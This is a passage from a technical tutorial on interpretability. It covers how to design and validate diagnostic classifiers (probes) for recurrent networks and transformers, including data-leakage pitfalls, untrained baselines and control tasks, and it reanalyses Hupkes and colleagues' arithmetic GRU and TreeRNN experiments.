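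Sometimes the target is too fine, and a researcher who scores only the exact state will miss coarser information that the network tracks reliably. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained networks to keep track of rearrangements. One transformer had to choose among 12 possible arrangements of four objects. It chose the right arrangement only 24.98 per cent of the time, but picked the correct group of four arrangements 99.96 per cent of the time. Linear probes on the transformers' hidden states also recovered the group, but stayed near chance on the arrangement within it.

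### Linear or with a hidden layer

Hupkes and colleagues wanted the classifier to read out a value rather than compute it. In an expression such as (8 − (5 − 2)), the cumulative mode before the 2 depends on two operators. Suppose a network only stores these operators in two cells, as $s_1$ and $s_2$, with $+1$ for plus and $-1$ for minus. The mode is their product, $s_1 s_2$, and a more powerful classifier could compute it from the two cells, making it look as if the network had done so.

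No linear classifier can compute the mode from the two signs in all four cases. If the operators are equal, the mode is plus, so $w_1 + w_2 + a$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + a$ must both be positive, and adding them shows that $a$ is positive. If the operators differ, the same reasoning shows that $a$ is negative, which is a contradiction. A classifier with a small hidden layer can compute the mode, so it would succeed even if the network stored only the two signs and not the mode itself.

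Jumelet and Hupkes give a second reason. Their language model's output layer is linear, so it could extract anything that a linear classifier can extract from the final hidden state. Similarly, every gate inside the network starts from a weighted sum of the previous hidden state.

A low score from a linear classifier is ambiguous, because the variable may be absent or the state may encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Some targets need a larger classifier. In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) used a single dense layer to predict the stack depth, but trained a second LSTM to recover the list of brackets that the network had read. The risk that a larger classifier computes the target itself seems smaller for the brackets, since they were inputs to the network and the classifier only has to recover them from the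 state.

### Hidden state, cell state or gates

In an SRN or GRU, the hidden state is the obvious choice because it is all that the network carries forward. An LSTM carries forward both a hidden state and a cell state. Its hidden state is $o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$, so when the output gate is near 0, a value can sit in the cell state and leave almost no trace in the hidden state. If a variable is readable only from the cell state, the LSTM is storing it, but the output layer and the next step's gates have little access to it at that moment. Sennhauser and Berwick concatenated the two vectors. This is the safer way to find out whether the LSTM retains a variable at all, but it doubles the number of weights to fit and doesn't show which vector holds the variable.

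Giulianelli and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to each of their ten components, to predict whether a sentence's main verb was singular or plural. On sentences where the language model itself preferred the correct verb form, the average accuracies were:

| Component | First layer | Second layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Cell state | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.86 |
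| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The choice of layer mattered much more here than the choice of component.

Scores for gates are harder to interpret. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the output layer reads the hidden state directly, whereas the network uses a gate's values only after a multiplication and a non-linearity. A classifier for gates should therefore probably be non-linear. But they warn that a non-linear classifier may infer features that the network never uses and that are readable only because the network projects low-dimensional word vectors into a high-dimensional space.

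Each gate in their GRU has 15 values, and each value is the logistic function of a weighted sum of the 15 entries of the old state and the two entries of the word vector. A non-linear classifier could undo the logistic function, recover 15 weighted sums of these 17 numbers, and use them to reconstruct most of the old state and the current word. It might then decode almost any information in the old state, regardless of how the gate used it. I think gates are therefore a poor choice for a first test of an algorithm.

 

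### One classifier for all steps or one per step

A single classifier for all steps tests the strong claim that the network represents the variable in the same way throughout the sentence. It also has more training data, since with expressions of 33 symbols, a classifier for one step can use only a thirty-third of the stored states.

Training a separate classifier for each time step can find a variable even if its representation changes between steps. Giulianelli and colleagues used this method to track whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. The method needs sentences that line up, for instance with the subject and verb always the same distance apart. It is also useless for some targets, such as the number of symbols read so far. At step 4 that number is always 4, so a classifier trained on that step alone can score perfectly without using the state.

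A network may also change how it encodes information some time after receiving it. Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández found that their classifiers could soon no longer predict details a user had given, such as the type of restaurant. To check whether the network had changed the encoding rather than lost the information, they trained classifiers that started predicting a few words after the detail appeared, but accuracy did not improve.

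### Splitting the data

Neighbouring states in a sentence resemble each other, and their targets are often equal. In the expression traced earlier, ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), the cumulative result is 5 for four steps in a row. If a random split puts two of these steps in the training set and two in the test set, the classifier can succeed on the test steps by recognising near-copies of training states. Splitting by sentence prevents this, as long as the sentences are different.

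Training and test sets are often not independent. The arithmetic language has only 21 expressions with one number and 882 with two, so a sample of 3,000 of either kind must contain repeats. Published benchmarks have the same problem. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines 128 time-series datasets and finds that in 41 of them the test set is not independent of the training set. In 17 of these, at least one test series is an exact copy of a training series, and in one dataset such copies make up 37 per cent of the test set.

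In a recurrent network, two sentences that begin with the same symbols produce identical states until they diverge. Long arithmetic expressions all start with a bracket, so there is one possible state after the first symbol, 22 after the second and only 64 after the third. These early states end up in both the training and test sets even when the data is split by sentence. It makes sense to exclude a step from the test score if a training sentence begins with the same symbols up to that step.

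Leakage usually inflates the score, but it can also lower it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset of nearly identical pairs of examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier gave the test example the label of its training counterpart, and accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244, far below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 0.56. Accuracy well below 0.5 on a balanced two-way task is a good reason to inspect the split.

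Researchers can check directly whether related sentences inflate a classifier's score by repeating the analysis with those sentences kept in the same part of the data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect corrupted reasoning traces in five language models. Keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUC by no more than 0.003, so the high scores did not come from problems shared between the training and test data.

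Testing a classifier on sentences longer than those it was trained on is a harder test, but it needs a control. Accuracy may drop because the classifier learned something that works only on short sentences, or because the network's states get worse on long ones. To separate the two, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, trained one classifier on easy examples and a control on all examples, then tested both on the hard ones, using states from the transformer BERT. For parts of speech, a classifier trained on sentences of under 17 words and tested on those of over 29 scored at most 3 points below the control. For grammatical relations between words, a classifier trained only on neighbouring words never exceeded 46 per cent on words at least five positions apart, and adding pairs two positions apart to its training raised this to at most 62 per cent. The control reached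 up to 85 per cent, so most of the failure came from the classifier's training data.

### Targets that track sentence position

Many interesting variables change systematically over the course of a sentence. Stack depth, for example, starts low and has to return to zero by the end. If the states encode position, a classifier can predict depth well from position alone. Researchers can detect this by training a second classifier on only the position number, which will score nearly as high as the one trained on the states.

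Lakretz and colleagues dealt with the problem when they chose sentences for predicting depth, the number of open phrases at each word. They generated 300 sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words, then sampled words evenly across all possible combinations of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8. In the resulting 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences, position no longer helped much in predicting depth. A linear regression with an L2 penalty still reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 on test data, and adding word frequency as a predictor had a negligible effect. This kind of sampling removes position as an explanation, but showing that the network learned to represent the variable requires other controls, such as an untrained baseline.

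### Errors in preparing the data

Other mistakes produce a plausible number and no error message:

| Mistake | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Targets are one step early or late | The score rises when the target sequence shifts by one step |
| Too few sentences for the number of units | The fit is nearly perfect on the training set and poor on the test set |
| Choosing the layer or penalty on the test set | The score drops on a third set of sentences |
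| Input differs from what the network saw in training | The network's own task performance drops too |

An error in preparing the inputs can turn a positive result into a null one. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports an analysis in which the software added the beginning-of-text marker twice and the classifier's AUC was 0.534, close to chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUC and the choice of layer. It is therefore worth checking, before fitting the classifier, that the network still performs its original task as well as it should on the inputs used to collect the states.

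## Checking that a high score reflects what the network learned

A diagnostic classifier can predict its target accurately on new sentences even if the network never learned to compute that target. A recurrent network with random weights already mixes recent inputs into its state, and some targets are easy to work out from recent inputs. A flexible classifier can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive classifier with enough data can learn any task from it.

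### What an untrained network already carries

Take a toy network with two units that keep fixed fractions of their old values and add the new input:

$$a_t = 0.5\,a_{t-1} + x_t \qquad b_t = 0.2\,b_{t-1} + x_t$$

These weights are untrained, but a weighted sum of the two units still recovers information about earlier inputs. The current input cancels in $a_t - b_t$, and dividing by 0.3 gives $x_{t-1} + 0.7\,x_{t-2}$ plus smaller terms from earlier steps. With more units that decay at different rates, a linear classifier can isolate inputs from further back.

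Echo state networks use this principle. Their recurrent weights are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the layer that reads the network's state. Engineers have used them for speech recognition, language modelling and time series prediction. Fitting a diagnostic classifier to an untrained network is the same kind of procedure, because only the classifier is trained and the network's random weights don't change.

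Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how far such a readout can get. They compared trained LSTMs with an untrained one whose weights came from a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1. From the state at each word, a classifier with 1,000 hidden units predicted the word's part of speech (45 tags) or its supertag, a finer label for its grammatical role (1,327 tags). Another baseline used no network at all and gave each word its most frequent tag. The table shows the best recurrent layer of the untrained LSTM and of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences, in per cent correct:

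| Target | Labelled data used | Untrained LSTM | Language model | Most frequent tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | all | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertag | all | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Supertag | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

When the classifier was trained on all its data, training the LSTM improved part-of-speech accuracy by only 3 points. With 1 per cent of the data, the gap was 20 points, and the untrained LSTM did worse than the most-frequent-tag baseline. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a classifier with plenty of data can recover the neighbouring words from the LSTM's state and memorise the tags that go with particular combinations. To test this, they trained classifiers to predict the neighbouring words from the state, and the untrained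 LSTM did better than every trained one. Comparing trained and untrained networks at several amounts of classifier data is therefore much more informative than comparing them at one.

### The untrained baseline

The researcher gives random weights to a network of the same shape as the trained one, runs it on the same sentences, and fits a new classifier to the same targets, choosing its penalty separately. The trained network's score counts as evidence of learning only if it is clearly higher than the random network's.

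Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, give a striking example with arithmetic. Their LSTMs read expressions such as ((6+2)-(3+7)), with all results taken modulo 10. They then fitted linear regressors to the final state, to predict either the value of the expression or the depth of its syntax tree. These are the correlations between predictions and targets:

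| LSTM | Value | Tree depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Trained to predict the value | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Trained to predict the depth | −0.03 | 1.00 |

On its own, the 0.70 would look like good evidence that a network trained to compute values also learns to track nesting. But depth was even easier to decode before training. A likely reason is that deep expressions tend to end in several closing brackets, and the last few symbols strongly affect a random network's final state. The 0.97 for value is much better evidence, since the untrained network scored almost nothing. (The baseline could be higher for the arithmetic language of Hupkes and colleagues, where values don't wrap around at 10.)

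One random network may score unusually high or low, so it is better to use many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. If $k$ of $B$ untrained networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

A trained network that outscores twenty untrained ones is enough to reach a p-value of 0.048. The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analyses of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper applies its test to the transformer BERT. Classifiers for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from 100 randomised copies at any layer.

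The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. For a model that had to locate places on a map, the same paper kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through the random layers lowered it to about 0.38. If the baseline had used random word vectors too, a researcher would have credited the later layers with information that was already in the trained word vectors. For the arithmetic GRU, keeping the learned number vectors and randomising the recurrent weights would isolate what the recurrence learned.

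An even stricter baseline is a network trained on a different task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained networks on identical bracket strings, but some had to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and others only the number of open brackets. Jiang then trained classifiers to decode the bracket type from both groups. In the third of four layers of a transformer, their accuracy was 0.961 for the first group and 0.543 for the second, where chance is 0.5. The first group's high score was therefore not merely a result of training on bracket strings.

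### Control tasks and selectivity

Untrained baselines test the network. A control task tests the classifier, by giving it labels that it can only learn by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang assign every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keep that label wherever the word occurs. The word "run" might always count as a preposition, for example. They draw the labels from the real tag frequencies, so that the two tasks have similar proportions of each tag, and define

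$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Since the labels are consistent for each word, a classifier can learn them and apply them to new sentences. To do so, it has to identify the word from the state and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang fitted several classifiers to the first layer of ELMo, a large LSTM language model:

| Classifier | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
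| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised the score by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the arbitrary one. Shrinking it to 10 units barely lowered the score on the real task and greatly reduced memorisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the most popular way of restraining these classifiers, but it did not reliably help.

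Selectivity can also change the comparison between networks. A linear classifier scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained LSTM, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the classifier relied much less on word identity in ELMo, so it had to use something the network had learned.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the way to check a classifier and says that high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property. This claim is too strong for targets that change from step to step. A classifier could predict stack depth from position alone and fail completely on labels tied to word identity, so its selectivity would be high even if the network did not track depth.

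The control therefore has to match the shortcut that the classifier might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses classifiers to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a classifier could use position as a shortcut. The study has two controls for this. One gives all states at a position the same random label, so a classifier can learn the labels only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, so they must have picked up differences between states at the same position.

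### Baselines that see only the input

A classifier that never sees the network's state gives another lower bound. In the simplest version, its only input is the current symbol. For the recursive result in a fully right-branching expression with nine numbers, this classifier can get 16 of the 33 steps exactly right, because the result is 0 after each of the eight opening brackets and equals the number just read after each of the first eight numbers. For the cumulative result, the current symbol is nearly useless if plus and minus are equally common, because every number after the first is as likely to lower the total as to raise it. A high score on the cumulative result would therefore be much stronger evidence of what the network learned than the same score on the recursive result.

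Other versions use slightly more of the input. Jiang tested three on the bracket strings, at closing brackets that exposed a bracket opened at least eight symbols earlier. A classifier given only the current symbol predicted the type of the exposed bracket with an accuracy of 0.496, and one given only the position scored 0.499, but one given the number of brackets of each kind that had occurred reached 0.755. Jiang then built a test set in which these counts, and the last four symbols, were the same for both answers. Classifiers given the counts, the last four symbols or both scored exactly 0.5 on it. The figures for the transformer quoted earlier come from this set.

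Stack depth needs even more care. It is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so any state that roughly accumulates its inputs will make depth easy to decode.

Several studies combine input-only baselines with randomised labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tries to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, requires both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces the hidden states with counts of short character sequences from the input text. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) explains why both kinds of control are needed. Some controls score at chance by construction and only verify that the analysis is implemented correctly, whereas a useful baseline can contain real information about the label. The study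 tries to decode from video models whether they have seen enough of a video to answer a question, so its classifiers have to outperform a baseline based on elapsed time. Simple pixel statistics reached an AUC of 0.58 to 0.66.

### A control task for the running total

Suppose a researcher has decoded the cumulative result from the 15-unit arithmetic GRU and wants to know whether the classifier did some of the arithmetic itself. Giving each symbol a random label would be a poor control, because the label would depend only on the current symbol, while the cumulative result depends on all the symbols so far.

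It is better to keep the cumulative program and change what the numbers are worth. The researcher shuffles the integers from −10 to 10, gives each number its new value, and runs the program as before. For ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), one such shuffle gives:

| Number read | Mode before it | Real total | Arbitrary value | Control total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | + | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | − | 3 | 9 | −11 |
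| 3 | + | 6 | 4 | −7 |
| 7 | − | −1 | 1 | −8 |

The control total requires the same handling of brackets and signs as the real one, and it has the same spread if the expressions use all 21 integers equally often. But training did not reward the network for computing it. A classifier that reads a finished total from the state should therefore fail on the control, while one that recovers the individual numbers and adds them up itself could do well on both.

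Some shuffles are unsuitable because the new values correlate too strongly with the original integers. Every number enters both totals with the same sign, so if the numbers are independent, the correlation between the totals equals the correlation between the integers and their new values. Across random shuffles, this correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a classifier that uses only the real total could easily score 0.2 on the control without learning the new values. The researcher should discard these shuffles and average over several of the others.

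Totals are numbers, so selectivity in terms of accuracy does not apply. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a ratio of errors instead:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real target}}{\text{error on the control target}}$$

With squared errors of 4 on the real totals and 40 on the control, this gives 0.9. That study shuffled its targets across examples ten times and averaged the results. The shuffled targets follow no rule, so no classifier can predict them on new data, however powerful it is. Jiang's control shows the same thing for step-by-step targets. When Jiang shuffled whole sequences of depths between bracket strings, accuracy was between 0.2415 and 0.2432, about the same as the 0.2423 obtained from position alone. The arithmetic control is more demanding because its labels follow a rule that also holds for new expressions.

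The cumulative mode needs a different control because changing the values of the numbers does not affect it. One option is to pick ten of the 21 integers at random and define a control mode that flips at these integers instead of at the minus sign. Each closing bracket restores the control mode to what it was before the matching opening bracket. This again creates a variable that places the same demands on memory but that the network does not need.

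The researcher then fits classifiers for the real and control targets to both the trained network and untrained ones. If training produced the running total, only the classifier for the real target on the trained network should score well. If classifiers for the real total also scored well on untrained networks, that would mean that mixing the inputs is enough. Good scores for both targets would mean that the classifier is computing them itself.

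A linear regressor on 15 units has only 16 parameters, so it can't reproduce 21 arbitrary values well and will probably do poorly on the control task whatever the network does. The untrained baseline is therefore a more informative check for this regressor. The control task becomes important when the researcher adds a hidden layer to the regressor.

### Three speech models and two methods of analysis

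Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, tested how much the effect of training depends on the analysis. They looked for information about phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, in three networks: a speech recognition transformer with 12 encoder layers, a network with four GRU layers that matches images with spoken captions, and a speech recogniser with nearly the same GRU layers. The last made errors on 24.4 per cent of words, because they had designed it to resemble the image-matching network rather than to perform well.

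Researchers have compared diagnostic classifiers with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. RSA measures how similar the network's activations are for each pair of inputs. It then correlates these similarities with the similarities between the same pairs in a reference description, such as a phoneme transcription. The basic version has no weights to fit, so it can't learn the task itself.

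Chrupała and colleagues applied each method at two scales:

| | Single time step | Whole utterance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | predicts the current phoneme | predicts which phonemes occur anywhere |
| RSA | compares steps with the same or different phonemes | compares transcriptions by edit distance |

They averaged the activations over time, using equal or learned weights, to get one vector per utterance. They scored the classifiers by the share of errors removed relative to always choosing the most common label, and repeated everything on untrained networks.

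The single-step classifier clearly separated trained from untrained weights in the transformer. In the image-matching network, the trained and untrained scores were close at every layer, and the GRU speech recogniser showed the same general pattern. Single-step RSA gave low correlations and separated trained from untrained weights poorly in all three networks. On whole utterances, both methods showed a clear effect of training, and the image-matching network's trained and untrained scores diverged from the first recurrent layer onwards. Chrupała and colleagues write that if they had used only the single-step classifier, they would have concluded that training has just a weak effect on how recurrent networks encode phonology.

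They explain the difference by how the networks are connected. Each layer of a random GRU recombines the features below it and mixes in those from neighbouring time steps. This makes phonemes easier for a linear classifier to pick out, so its score rises in higher layers. In a random transformer, each time step combines information from all the others from the first layer on, so the score stays flat.

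They also checked that the results for the image-matching network weren't a side effect of similar pictures having similar captions. After they controlled for visual similarity, the activations in the top recurrent layers still helped substantially in predicting how similar two transcriptions were.

Chrupała and colleagues recommend always running untrained baselines, using more than one method, and adding whole-utterance analyses to single-step ones. The last recommendation needs some caution. They treat sensitivity to training as an advantage in a method, but they also note that averaging a random GRU's activations over time gives uninformative vectors near zero. Part of the large gap between trained and untrained networks at the utterance level may therefore arise because averaging destroys information in the untrained network. Averaging also helps little in testing an algorithm such as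 the cumulative strategy, which makes a different prediction at every step.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Another check is to apply the method to a network whose algorithm is known. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four LSTMs by hand. The simplest determines whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its single cell, with all gates open, adds $v = \tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$ for every a and subtracts $v$ for every b, so the cell state is always $v$ times the difference between the two counts. A more complex one uses a stack to predict the next closing bracket. A stack of up to four items takes nine units: three for the lower items, one for the top item, four that record the height as a row of ones, and one that marks an empty stack.

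Hao used these networks to test five methods for producing heatmaps of which input symbols mattered, and each method failed on at least one network. The networks are just as suitable for testing diagnostic classifiers, because we can work out in advance what a classifier should find. In the counting network, a linear regressor on the cell state should recover the count perfectly, with a weight of about 2.16. A linear regressor on the hidden state, which is the tanh of the cell state, should do much worse, because the hidden state rises by 0.98 as the count goes from 0 to 5 but by only 0.02 from 5 to 10. Since the network counts correctly, a poor score on the hidden state would be a fault of the linear readout.

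Another of Hao's networks imitates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads. Each unit stands for one combination of automaton state and current symbol, and only one unit is on at a time. A linear classifier can attach any label to any unit, so it will perfectly decode both the automaton's state and arbitrary labels for the input symbols. Its selectivity will therefore be zero, even though the network stores the state by design.

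### Whether the controls are too strict

The automaton shows that a control can reject information that is really there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a similar problem in practice. Its method, which prompts a language model for labels, scored 74.48 per cent on arbitrary part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points lower than on the real ones. This made it the least selective method in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the classifier alone.

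Untrained baselines face a similar objection, because an untrained network may also carry the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own results. Only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies at part-of-speech classification. The other layers also carry that information, but so do their randomised copies, because much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

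Training an echo state network never changes its recurrent weights, so every variable is exactly as decodable from the recurrent state before training as after. Comparing the network with an untrained baseline would therefore lead researchers to dismiss every variable, including those that the trained output layer depends on.

I think the objection is right about whether information is present, but it doesn't show that a high score is evidence for a learned algorithm. Whether the network uses the information is a separate question, which interventions on the hidden state can test more directly.

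Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's can understate how much was learned, because, as Chrupała and Alishahi point out, a variable may be predictable from random activations in a completely different way than from learned ones. For tree depth, their LSTM trained to rewrite expressions with the operators in front had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the untrained one. The difference of 0.17 doesn't mean that only a small part of the trained network's representation of depth was learned. It is safer to report both scores and to repeat the comparison with less training data for the classifier, a condition in which Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM fell far behind the trained one.

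## What the arithmetic network was found to do

Hupkes and colleagues tested whether one trained GRU followed the cumulative or the recursive strategy. Its hidden states fitted the cumulative strategy much better, but fitted it poorly on right-branching expressions, where the network's answers were also poor.

### Training and accuracy

The experiment used 20 SRNs and 20 GRUs, each trained on 3,000 expressions from each of L1, L2, L4, L5 and L7, or 15,000 in total. The networks differed in their initial weights and in which expressions they received. Each had 15 hidden units and two-dimensional word vectors, which were learned along with the weights. A linear layer computed the answer from the last hidden state, and the loss was the squared error of that answer, so the networks received no feedback on brackets or intermediate results. Excluding the word vectors and the output layer, each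 GRU had only 810 weights and biases, and each SRN had 270.

The test expressions had one to nine numbers, including lengths 3, 6, 8 and 9, which were missing from the training set. Three SRNs had high errors even on expressions with three numbers. Hupkes and colleagues found it unclear whether the other 17 had learned anything about structure. In the thesis, Hupkes adds that even the best SRN did much worse than the average gated network. The short version of the article concludes that SRNs cannot find a general solution, but a single training set-up doesn't support so strong a claim.

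For most GRUs, the mean squared error rose slowly with expression length. The thesis reports no extra error at the lengths missing from training. The 2018 abstract says that performance deteriorates "somewhat", while *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) says of the same experiment that it "quickly deteriorates". Part of the rise occurs because longer expressions tend to have answers further from zero. Always answering 0 would give a mean squared error of about 37 on single numbers and 330 on expressions with nine numbers.

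### What the classifiers decoded

The diagnostic analysis covers only the GRU with the best performance. Hupkes and colleagues fitted linear classifiers for the cumulative result, the recursive result and the cumulative mode (whether the next number should be added or subtracted). These are their main figures:

| Target | Test expressions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative result | 5,000 with nine numbers | correlation 0.95 |
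| Recursive result | 5,000 with nine numbers | correlation 0.52 |
| Cumulative mode | up to five numbers | accuracy 0.98 to 1.0 |
| Cumulative mode | nine numbers | accuracy 0.93 |

The mode accuracy is well above what guessing would achieve. If plus and minus are equally common, always answering "plus" is correct for 55 to 76 per cent of the symbols in a nine-number expression, depending on the bracketing.

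A correlation of 0.95 allows sizeable errors. The running totals in random nine-number expressions have a standard deviation of about 13, so if the correlation pools all symbols, the typical error is about 4, not much less than the average size of the numbers (5.2). In the 2016 paper, Veldhoen and colleagues also noted relatively high errors when decoding the result for single numbers and the mode for expressions with two numbers. Single numbers may be a special case because they are the only expressions that don't begin with a bracket.

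The 0.52 for the recursive result does not prove that the network lacks this value. In an example from Merin, a standard probe had an accuracy of only 0.59 on a number that a language model had certainly copied, while a comparison of matched prompts recovered it perfectly. Hupkes and colleagues tested only the current recursive result, not the unfinished results that a recursive network would have to store. Their case against the recursive strategy therefore depends on how much better the cumulative result fits.

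That comparison is informative only where the two results differ, which can happen inside any bracket that opens after a plus or a minus. The contrast is clearest when the bracket is subtracted. Decoded values were plotted for two expressions, one of which is (((−6 + 10) − (((5 − 7) − 6) − −6)) − (10 − (8 + 5))). While the network reads the four numbers in the first subtracted bracket, the cumulative result goes from −1 to 6, 12 and back to 6, whereas the recursive result goes from 5 to −2, −8 and back to −2. They move in opposite directions, so a decoded curve can't follow both. In the plots, the classifier for the cumulative result followed its target much more closely than the classifier for the recursive result did.

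### Smooth curves where the hypothesis jumps

The decoded value changes at every symbol, while its target, the cumulative result, stays constant until the next number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues suggest a refined hypothesis in which the network integrates information more gradually. A GRU can easily do this, because an update gate of 0.5 moves a unit only halfway towards its candidate value.

Imprecise decoding could produce the same shape. Every symbol changes the hidden state, and a classifier with errors this large probably doesn't cancel out all the changes irrelevant to the total. Measuring the error at each distance from the last number could distinguish the two explanations. If integration is gradual, the decoded total should get closer to the correct value over the symbols after a number, whereas merely imprecise decoding should show no such trend.

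### Left- and right-branching expressions

The classifiers for the cumulative strategy did extremely well on left-branching expressions and badly on right-branching ones. The two kinds of expression differ in several ways that matter here:

| | Left-branching, nine numbers | Right-branching, nine numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The GRU's own answers | much more accurate | much less accurate |
| Classifiers for the cumulative strategy | excellent | low accuracy |
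| Symbols at which the two strategies' results can differ | 0 of 33 | 28 of 33 |
| What decides the sign of a number | the operator just before it | whether the count of minuses so far is odd or even |
| Always answering "plus" for the mode | 76% correct | 55% correct |

The good fit is therefore limited to cases where both strategies predict the same values, so it does not show which strategy the network follows, or even that it uses the brackets. A network that ignored the brackets and applied each operator to the next number would answer every left-branching expression correctly, and its running total would match both strategies throughout. It would fail on many mixed expressions, so the evidence for the cumulative strategy has to come from those.

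On right-branching expressions, some of the classifiers' failure probably comes from the network's errors. After the last symbol, the cumulative result is the answer, and the output layer is a linear readout like the classifier. If the output layer gets the answer wrong, the hidden state may not contain the correct result.

The network may find these expressions hard because it misses sign reversals, rather than because of the stack, on which the 2016 and 2018 papers disagreed. In a right-branching expression, every minus reverses the sign of all later numbers, so one missed reversal makes the rest of the total wrong. The networks trained on expressions with at most six operators, and expressions with nine numbers have eight. If missed reversals are the cause, right-branching expressions with only plus signs should be easy. Slow integration is a less likely cause, because a new number arrives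 at about every third symbol in both kinds of expression.

The recursive strategy could explain the difference in errors at least as well as the cumulative one, because it stores only zeros for a left-branching expression but up to seven unfinished results for a right-branching one with nine numbers. Only the decoding results on mixed expressions clearly favour the cumulative strategy.

### A tree-structured network with a visible solution

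Hupkes and colleagues also trained eight tree-structured networks, usually called recursive neural networks or TreeRNNs. These receive the bracketing of an expression as a tree, so they don't need to read the brackets as words. At each pair of brackets, the network combines the vectors for the left part $x_1$, the operator $x_2$ and the right part $x_3$ into a single vector:

$$p = \tanh(W_L x_1 + W_M x_2 + W_R x_3 + b)$$

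The network applies this function to the innermost brackets first and works outwards, so it follows the recursive order by construction. The researchers only had to find out how the function adds and subtracts. All the vectors have two entries, so the function has only 14 numbers (three 2 × 2 matrices and the two entries of $b$), and the researchers could plot every step on a plane.

The training task was to decide whether one expression was smaller than, equal to or larger than another. Six of the eight networks reached an accuracy of 0.98 to 0.99 on expressions with up to nine numbers, and the other two stayed at chance. The plots show how the best network combines two parts:

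1. **Project.** The word vectors for the numbers lie along a diagonal in no obvious order. $W_L$ and $W_R$ map them onto two nearly perpendicular lines, where their order becomes visible. $W_M$ sends plus and minus in roughly opposite directions.
2. **Sum.** Adding the three projections and $b$ gives a point near the horizontal axis for plus or near the vertical axis for minus.
3. **Squash.** One coordinate of this point is well above 1, and tanh brings it down to about 1. The other coordinate is already between −1 and 1 and continues to distinguish the values.

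The results of additions therefore lie on one line and the results of subtractions on another. When these results become parts of a larger expression, $W_L$ and $W_R$ map both lines onto the same two perpendicular lines that they map single numbers onto, so the same 14 parameters work at every level. A plot of 2,000 expressions containing nine numbers each showed the same arrangement.

To compare this network with the GRU, Hupkes and colleagues trained another network, with one hidden layer, to predict an expression's value from the first network's final vector. The errors grew smoothly with the expression's length and also grew with the depth of its tree, whichever way it branched, while the GRU's errors depended strongly on the direction of branching. This contrast is weak evidence against recursion in the GRU, because right-branching expressions would also be harder for a recursive program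 that reads from left to right.

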